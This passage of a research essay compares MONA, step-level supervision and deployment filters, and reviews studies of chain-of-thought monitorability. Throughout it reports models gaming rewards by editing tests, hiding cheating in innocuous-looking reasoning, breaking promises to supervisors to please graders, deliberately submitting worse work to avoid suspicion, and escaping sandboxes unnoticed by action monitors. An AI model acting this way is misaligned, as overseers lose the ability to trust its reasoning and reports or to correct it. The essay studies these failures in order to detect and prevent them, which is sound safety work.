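6. The agent finishes the task for real, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They used the second kind in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The third has a less obvious risk. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

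Heath tried replacing perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned version. With the best version, the agent never gamed the camera but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Most runs used a single random seed and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to game anything. The approval score also subtracted a classifier's estimate that the agent was gaming the camera. The overseer had therefore learned to recognise this form of gaming, so the experiment does not test MONA's main promise, that the overseer need not recognise gaming.

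### Most step-level training lacks this benefit

Training removes the incentive for multi-step gaming only if later rewards do not count towards earlier steps and each step's score does not depend on what happens after it. Most step-level training fails at least one of these conditions.

Uesato and colleagues came close to rewarding steps without regard to the outcome when they trained with a process reward model (PRM). They treated each step as a separate episode, so a step gained nothing from what came later, but the PRM had started as a copy of the outcome reward model. MiniMax adds a performance reward to its process rewards, and Ye and colleagues added PRM scores to the outcome reward in one of their experiments. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists other methods that combine step scores with test-case results or add them to another reward.

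Under such a mixture, the policy gets the highest reward by taking steps that look good and lead to a high measured outcome. This was enough to produce gaming in the test-writing and loan environments. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, adds that every extra component of a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

This kind of training never protected against multi-step gaming, so a developer who stops training on a step checker and uses it only at deployment does not lose that protection. The developer does lose the training penalty for gaming that the checker recognises. The next section discusses whether that penalty teaches the policy to stop gaming or to hide it.

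### Detecting a bad plan

A filter can stop a gamed result only if it detects a problem with that result. MONA requires less of its overseer, as the test-writing experiment shows. The model that scored the tests checked only validity and correctness, so ten copies of an easy but correct test could score as high as ten varied ones. That model would have let the copies through if it had been used as a filter. Its scores were good enough for MONA because the policy got no extra reward for writing easy tests.

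The loan monitor would have been just as weak a filter. Its average penalty for the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues did not test it as a deployment filter, but with penalties that low it would have rejected almost nothing.

The results of even a good filter depend on how often the policy games its task. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of gamed attempts and passes 95% of honest ones.

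| Gamed attempts before filtering | Gamed attempts among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% |

Training determines the numbers in the left column. If it has reinforced one trick until the policy uses it every time, every candidate has that flaw, and best-of-N can only choose among flawed candidates. Late in training, the test-writing policy used the same trick more and more consistently, so sampling more attempts would not have helped much. If the checker preferred the trick, best-of-N would have favoured it even when it was rare.

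A filter that detects the trick could still reject every candidate and return nothing. That is a good result when an agent is about to take a harmful action, though the user's task still doesn't get done.

### A policy that knows about the checker

A frozen policy cannot learn from the checker's scores, but it may still believe that something is checking its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies how such beliefs affect behaviour. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model acts on what it believes a grader rewards, and it counts a monitor at deployment as a grader.

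They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and got a coding task that it could not finish without the tool.

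| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. A summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

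Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs in the model about the grader's preferences in harmless coding style, such as which kind of loop it preferred. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often, though the strength of the trend varied by task. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little over training.

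The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a similar policy might behave well if it expected a checker to reject dishonest work. But it might behave worse on steps it thought nobody was checking. It might also aim for steps that look right to the checker, even if they are wrong.

A model can adapt to a checker without further training. A user asked one late version for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, but on tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases. The researchers also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's correct labels without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately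 worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A filter that checked only the submitted solution would probably have missed this.

Rewarding a policy for gaming may also affect its behaviour on other tasks. In GPT-OSS-120B, training to game rewards increased the effect of beliefs about the grader on coding-style tests from 33 to 86 percentage points. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. If gaming during training makes a policy more inclined to please graders in general, a filter that blocks the original trick does not remove that inclination.

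None of these experiments tested a policy with a deployment filter. The beliefs were artificial, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training a released model would get. Højmark and colleagues also did not compare outcome training with step-level training. Training on step scores also rewards a policy for satisfying a grader, so it might not avoid the problem. Even MONA leaves an incentive to win approval for the current step.

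### What MONA costs and leaves open

Outcome training does not always reward gaming. It rarely does so in mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, a policy has to try a trick before training can reinforce it, and in the auction experiment even profitable tricks did not last. A filter can also catch many ordinary faults, and a person who saw ten identical tests would probably reject them.

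MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the test-writing environment, the policy could still write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. A chatbot can also game its reward in one step by telling users what they want to hear. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as policies become more capable.

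MONA can also reduce performance, because it gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which expert players at first thought was a blunder. A system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn that move. In 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They see a stronger case for MONA where developers cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them.

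Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much larger downside. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he analyses a version of process supervision proposed by Holden Karnofsky. Its essential features are that the AI cannot act on the outside world while it thinks, that people sometimes judge its proposed next step without carrying it out, and that their judgment trains only the thinking that led to that step. The thinking can be long and unreadable.

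Byrnes agrees that this addresses a real problem. An AI might do something slightly manipulative without anyone noticing, get better results, and have the behaviour reinforced until it becomes dangerous. If training never uses the real consequences of an action, it cannot reinforce manipulation in this way.

Byrnes objects that training an AI on a reviewer's approval of each step could make it less capable, because the reviewer lacks the knowledge the AI has built up over the whole project. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To recognise this as the one useful question among thousands of similar ones, the reviewer might have to redo much of the design work. The training also rewards the AI only for how reasonable the question looks, not for the answer it gets. Byrnes suspects that an advanced AI trained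 this way might be unable to achieve anything significant.

Farquhar and colleagues' results are a partial answer, because the MONA policy in the test-writing environment wrote better code than the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But each task took only two steps, so the overseer needed little context, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns long projects by much more capable systems. He also assumes these systems will learn somewhat like the human brain does, and says his conclusions might not apply to language models.

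He also points to a danger that MONA is not designed to prevent. An AI might never do anything manipulative during training and still develop goals of its own, because thinking about the future helps it predict what reviewers will approve. It might then act on those goals for the first time when it sees a good opportunity. Training would not have reinforced the harmful action, so removing the reward for it would not help. A filter could still block the action, but only if it flagged it as harmful before the AI acted.

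## Whether the written reasoning stays informative

A filter can stop a bad plan only if it can detect the plan, and with language models the evidence is often in the written reasoning. The best argument for checking only at deployment is that if the checker's scores are never used to train the policy, training doesn't reward reasoning for scoring well with the checker. But reasoning can become uninformative for other reasons, and the checker's scores can still end up influencing training.

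### When flagged reasoning costs reward

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. At first they only monitored a new reasoning model while OpenAI trained it on coding tasks. The model found two ways to get credit without doing the work. GPT-4o, prompted to look for cheating, caught 60% of these cases from the model's actions and outputs alone, and 95% when it could also read the written reasoning.

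The researchers then trained a smaller model on tasks in which it could edit the tests, despite being instructed not to. They could detect this cheating by restoring the original tests. One agent earned its reward by passing the tests, while another earned it only if GPT-4o, reading just the reasoning, also found nothing suspicious.

The first agent learned to cheat and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, GPT-4o caught nearly every case. The second agent cheated less and produced more real solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate. GPT-4o caught almost none of this cheating because the agent's reasoning looked like ordinary work. A developer without the restored tests would have seen the number of flags fall to almost zero and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

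Baker and colleagues also used the same monitor as a deployment filter, drawing attempts until one passed, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more real solutions than the agent trained only on tests, without more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the monitor-trained agent's accepted solutions, while it stayed low for the tests-only agent. But by the middle of training, the tests-only agent cheated so often that it frequently failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

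These results complicate OpenAI's 2023 claim that process supervision makes interpretable reasoning more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest using the reasoning for monitoring rather than putting such pressure on it, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. However, their monitor checked for signs of cheating, whereas a PRM for mathematics checks for wrong steps, so the experiment does not show that every kind of step-level training makes reasoning less informative.

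Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same effect in smaller models and measured it differently. They used mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning *z* tells a reader about the output *o* beyond what the prompt *x* already does:

*I* = average of log [ Pr(*o* given *x* and *z*) / Pr(*o* given *x*) ]

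If the output is equally likely whatever the reasoning, the ratio is 1 and *I* is 0. The same measure applies to a single property of the output, such as whether it cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy on that property by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is measured for that property. At *I* = 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A high *I* for the whole output doesn't guarantee a gain, since reasoning can reveal a lot about an answer without revealing whether it cheats.

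The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with known loopholes: Python programming, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language. On all three, adding a reward for satisfying a monitor lowered both the mutual information and the monitor's accuracy. In the programming task, the policy cheated less for about 400 training steps, then resumed cheating once it learned to get past the monitor. The researchers had encouraged the models to find the programming and mathematics loopholes, with examples in one case and hints in the other, so the results give little evidence of how often this would happen unprompted.

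### Reasoning that the model does not use

In the mathematics and theorem tasks, the monitor's accuracy also dropped sharply when the policies were rewarded only for the task, even though the monitor was not used in training. The policies wrote what looked like real work, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the loophole.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines the problem more broadly, with two measures. Causal importance is how much the policy's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token *k*, make the policy answer immediately, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it gives its original answer. With *p*_T for the complete reasoning of *T* tokens,

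causal importance = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and at most 1 bit.

Suppose the bus solution is cut only at the ends of its three lines, and the policy's probability of answering "4 buses" is 0.1 after the first line, 0.5 after the second and 0.95 after the third. The divergences are then 0.62, 0.21 and 0, and the causal importance is 0.28. If the probability is already 0.95 after the first line and stays there, the causal importance is 0, and the other two lines have no effect on the answer.

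To run the sufficiency test described earlier, the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. A solution passes if the second model gives the same answer both times.

Clear, complete reasoning may be a justification for an answer the policy had already settled on, while a few vague phrases may have determined the answer without helping a reader. Validity is separate from both clarity and influence on the answer. The false sum in the bus solution could have affected the answer, and the steps of a solution with no errors could have had no effect on it. So a low trace error does not show that the policy used the reasoning it wrote.

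The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on final answers for 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic problems. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

A second round of training, in which the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately without reasoning, suggests why. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained this way was about five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was about 18 points more accurate. When the model can learn a task without reasoning, outcome training does little to make its reasoning useful.

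A step checker can therefore give high scores to a solution that the policy did not use to reach its answer. This matters to someone reading the reasoning to find out why an agent is about to delete a file, though it may not matter to someone who wants a correct proof, since they can check the proof however the policy found it. The evidence comes from small models that had not been trained to reason at length, and policies probably rely more on their written reasoning when problems are harder.

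### Two findings about reinforcement learning

OpenAI's own measurements are more reassuring. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, gave a monitor 13 kinds of test and scored it by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. In one kind of evaluation, the agent gets a coding task that it cannot complete honestly, so if its code passes the tests, it must have cheated.

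Guan and colleagues applied the tests to versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max saved during reinforcement learning. In both runs, average monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the written reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but stress that they studied only two runs.

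In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reported much worse results. They trained three open-weight models on tasks where the reward contradicted the request:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to responses that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for scores for two responses that people had rated equally good, but the reward favoured the one written by Gemini over the one by Claude.
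- The prompt asked for working code, but the reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

After training, the models did what the reward favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A GPT-5.6 monitor that read the request and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, the models kept planning to stay within the word limit but then wrote up to three times as much. The training did not reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

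Several differences between the studies could explain the results.

| | Guan and colleagues | Yan and Hewitt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | OpenAI's usual training for two frontier models | Deliberately wrong, one task at a time |
| What the monitor looks for | Behaviour in 13 kinds of separate test | The behaviour that training had just rewarded |
| Measure | Average over many situations | Three specific faults |
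| Amount of training | Large frontier runs | 120 to 800 steps |

A frontier training run might contain some faulty rewards of the kind Yan and Hewitt studied without changing OpenAI's average much. Both findings can therefore be right, but in that case the average offers little reassurance about any particular fault.

A faulty reward does not always make reasoning uninformative, though. Baker and colleagues' first agent could earn credit by editing the tests, and its reasoning nearly always revealed the cheating. One likely reason is that editing tests takes planning. An agent has to find a test file and decide how to change it, and it tends to do this in its written reasoning. Writing too much or favouring Gemini needs no planning. Yan and Hewitt's coding results fit this explanation, since the monitor did better when the reasoning contained a draft of the code and failed in runs where the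 reasoning had shrunk to phrases like "Output code".

Two remedies did not help much. On the first task, removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted it, slightly lowered average monitorability, from 0.21 to 0.19. Replacing an older, weaker monitor with the GPT-5.6 monitor raised the average score across all tasks by only 0.09. A deployment checker that also read the output could count the words. The preference for Gemini is harder to catch because any single score can look reasonable.

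*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave an answer. A step checker examines the steps, so in the Gemini example it might find them all acceptable while the reason for the score appears nowhere in the written reasoning.

### What the model does not write down

A step checker can score only what the policy writes, and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

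One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Students get an average of 12 minutes per problem on the AIME, so a model with this ability could solve many of the problems used in the studies above before writing any steps. Its written solution might then be valid but reveal little about how it found the answer.

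Baker and colleagues had already pointed out that larger models do more computation per token, and so may need to write less to reach the same performance. Guan and colleagues found a partial remedy that developers can apply at deployment, which is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall.

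Factors other than length also affect how well written reasoning can be monitored. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that can repeat part of their internal computation before writing each token. When the number of repetitions doubled from four to eight, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the reasoning.

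Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told several models to alter their reasoning in some way. Where the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in only 1.7% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had earlier described low scores on such tests as good news for monitoring. The tests measure what a model can do on request, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. AISI also found that models still struggled to leave out specified content when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

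When an agent's written reasoning is missing, a checker can still examine its actions. OpenAI found that some of Astra's successful attacks in simulations contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. But checks on actions are weakening too. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had told the model to try to escape, and tested a version without its usual safeguards. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model still refused.

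Giving the checker the reasoning as well does not always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records it used or why the checker did worse with the reasoning. AISI notes that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found with GPT-4o that seeing the reasoning helped, so a developer has to test whether it helps a particular checker with a particular policy.

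### How a deployment checker leaks into training

As the first section noted, fine-tuning a policy on outputs that a checker selected lets the checker into training. Expert iteration means doing this, often for several rounds, and each round is best-of-N followed by training. If the policy learns to reproduce the kept attempts exactly, then for each type of attempt

new share ∝ old share × chance of being kept

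Suppose 70% of a policy's attempts at a coding task are honest, 29% are gamed with reasoning that reveals the gaming, and 1% are gamed with reasoning that hides it. All the gamed attempts pass the tests, but only 40% of the honest ones do. The checker passes 5% of the openly gamed attempts and 95% of all others. The developer keeps every attempt that passes both the tests and the checker, so an honest attempt has a 38% chance of being kept, an openly gamed one 5%, and a covertly gamed one 95%.

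| Rounds | Attempts flagged | Attempts gamed | Gamed attempts that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 30% | 92% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 8% | 59% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 58% | 5% |

After one round, the checker seems to have worked, and gaming has in fact fallen. By the fifth round, most attempts are gamed, yet the number of flags is at its lowest. If the developer had selected on tests alone, the policy would be worse, with 98% of attempts gamed by the fifth round, but the developer would know because the checker would still catch 92% of the gamed attempts.

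Real training is less predictable than this, since a policy that learns from honest attempts may stop gaming altogether. However, even a single round of training could make reasoning less informative. Guan and colleagues list deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, as one possible cause, and they describe it as one step of expert iteration against a reward on the content of reasoning.

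Choosing between versions of a model by checker score is a weaker form of training on that score. Suppose version A misbehaves in 10% of its attempts and the checker catches 90% of those cases, while version B misbehaves in 20% and the checker catches 30%. Ignoring false alarms, the checker flags 9% of A's attempts and 6% of B's, so a developer who wants fewer flags releases B.

A single choice among eight versions passes at most three bits of information from the checker to the model, far less than scores on millions of attempts do. But developers make such choices repeatedly, when selecting saved versions within a run, training settings and releases. To avoid the mistake, they need to know how much misbehaviour the checker misses. This requires tests where they can establish the truth without the checker, such as the impossible coding tasks. The tests also have to be varied. When Guan and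 colleagues trained a model not to mention three topics in its reasoning, only one of their 13 kinds of test showed a decline.

Training a new model on checker-approved answers from deployment logs amounts to one round of expert iteration, even if the people training it don't know about the checker. User ratings can have the same effect, because users rate only the answers the checker let through. A developer can avoid this by saving attempts before they are filtered, or by recording which logs the checker filtered and leaving those logs out of training.

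Fixing training tasks can also put a little pressure on the written reasoning. OpenAI used its monitor to find loopholes in its training environments and then closed them. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes the loopholes that models exploit openly and leaves the others, so training could gradually favour gaming that the monitor misses. They had found no evidence of this effect. But leaving known loopholes open would reward gaming directly.

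Finally, training pressure on the answer can affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in some cases. A developer who trains only the final answer to look harmless may therefore still change how the model reasons. Penalties for long reasoning are also a risk, since they reward the model for leaving out whatever it doesn't need to get the answer.

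### Training reasoning to be more informative

When outcome training makes reasoning less informative, other training may be able to reverse this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* added one or the other of its two measures to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model might raise its sufficiency score just by repeating the question in its reasoning, but scores also improved on a stricter version of the test that removed any paraphrase of the question.

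Yan and Hewitt showed a language model some of the policy's outputs with their rewards and had it infer what the reward favoured. They then retrained the policy to mention this in its reasoning. The share of reward-driven misbehaviour that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the task of scoring two responses.

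The broadest case comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, who turned mutual information into a separate stage of training. The policy writes *n* attempts at each prompt. Attempt *i*, with reasoning *z*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ, gets the reward

*r*ᵢ = (1 / length of *o*ᵢ) × log [ Pr(*o*ᵢ given *z*ᵢ) / average over *k* of Pr(*o*ᵢ given *z*ₖ) ]

Suppose there are two attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47, divided by the length. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after either attempt's reasoning, the reward is 0. The policy therefore gets more reward for reasoning that is specific to the output that follows it.

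The reward uses no labels or checker. The method focuses on the least informative attempts and limits how much the policy can change which outputs follow from given reasoning. Without that limit, the policy could give ordinary phrases private meanings, which would raise the mutual information without helping readers.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to cheat on programming tests while its reasoning looked innocent. All figures except those in the first row are averages over several runs.

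| | Attempts gamed | Correct solutions | Gamed attempts flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the gamed attempts. But the share of all attempts that were gamed and unflagged fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because gaming had become much rarer. The policy went back to writing reasoning that led to correct code, even though it received no reward for correct code.

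In another test, a customer-support model had learned from documents to hide product defects, and to keep its intentions out of its reasoning because a monitor was reading it. No reward had ever depended on the reasoning. A checker can also affect training in this way, because logs or articles that describe it can end up in the training data. After the extra training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.

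The method also made ordinary models somewhat easier to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small GPT-4.1 monitor read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether the model's response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. In a model trained to write shorter reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

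A policy might also game this reward, for example by copying its answer into its reasoning. The earlier paper on information theory tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B what the evaluator rewarded. After training, 55% of its reasoning chains contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under a standard prompt. With a fuller description of the reward, including how to exploit it, the share was only 26%. A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases under either description.

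The training signal does not come from a checker, so a developer could train a policy this way and still use a step checker only at deployment. The policy would no longer be trained purely on outcomes, but it would have no incentive to satisfy that checker. In the most dramatic cases, though, the researchers had deliberately made the reasoning uninformative. They have not shown that the method works on stronger agents whose reasoning became uninformative during normal training, or that its benefits survive further training.
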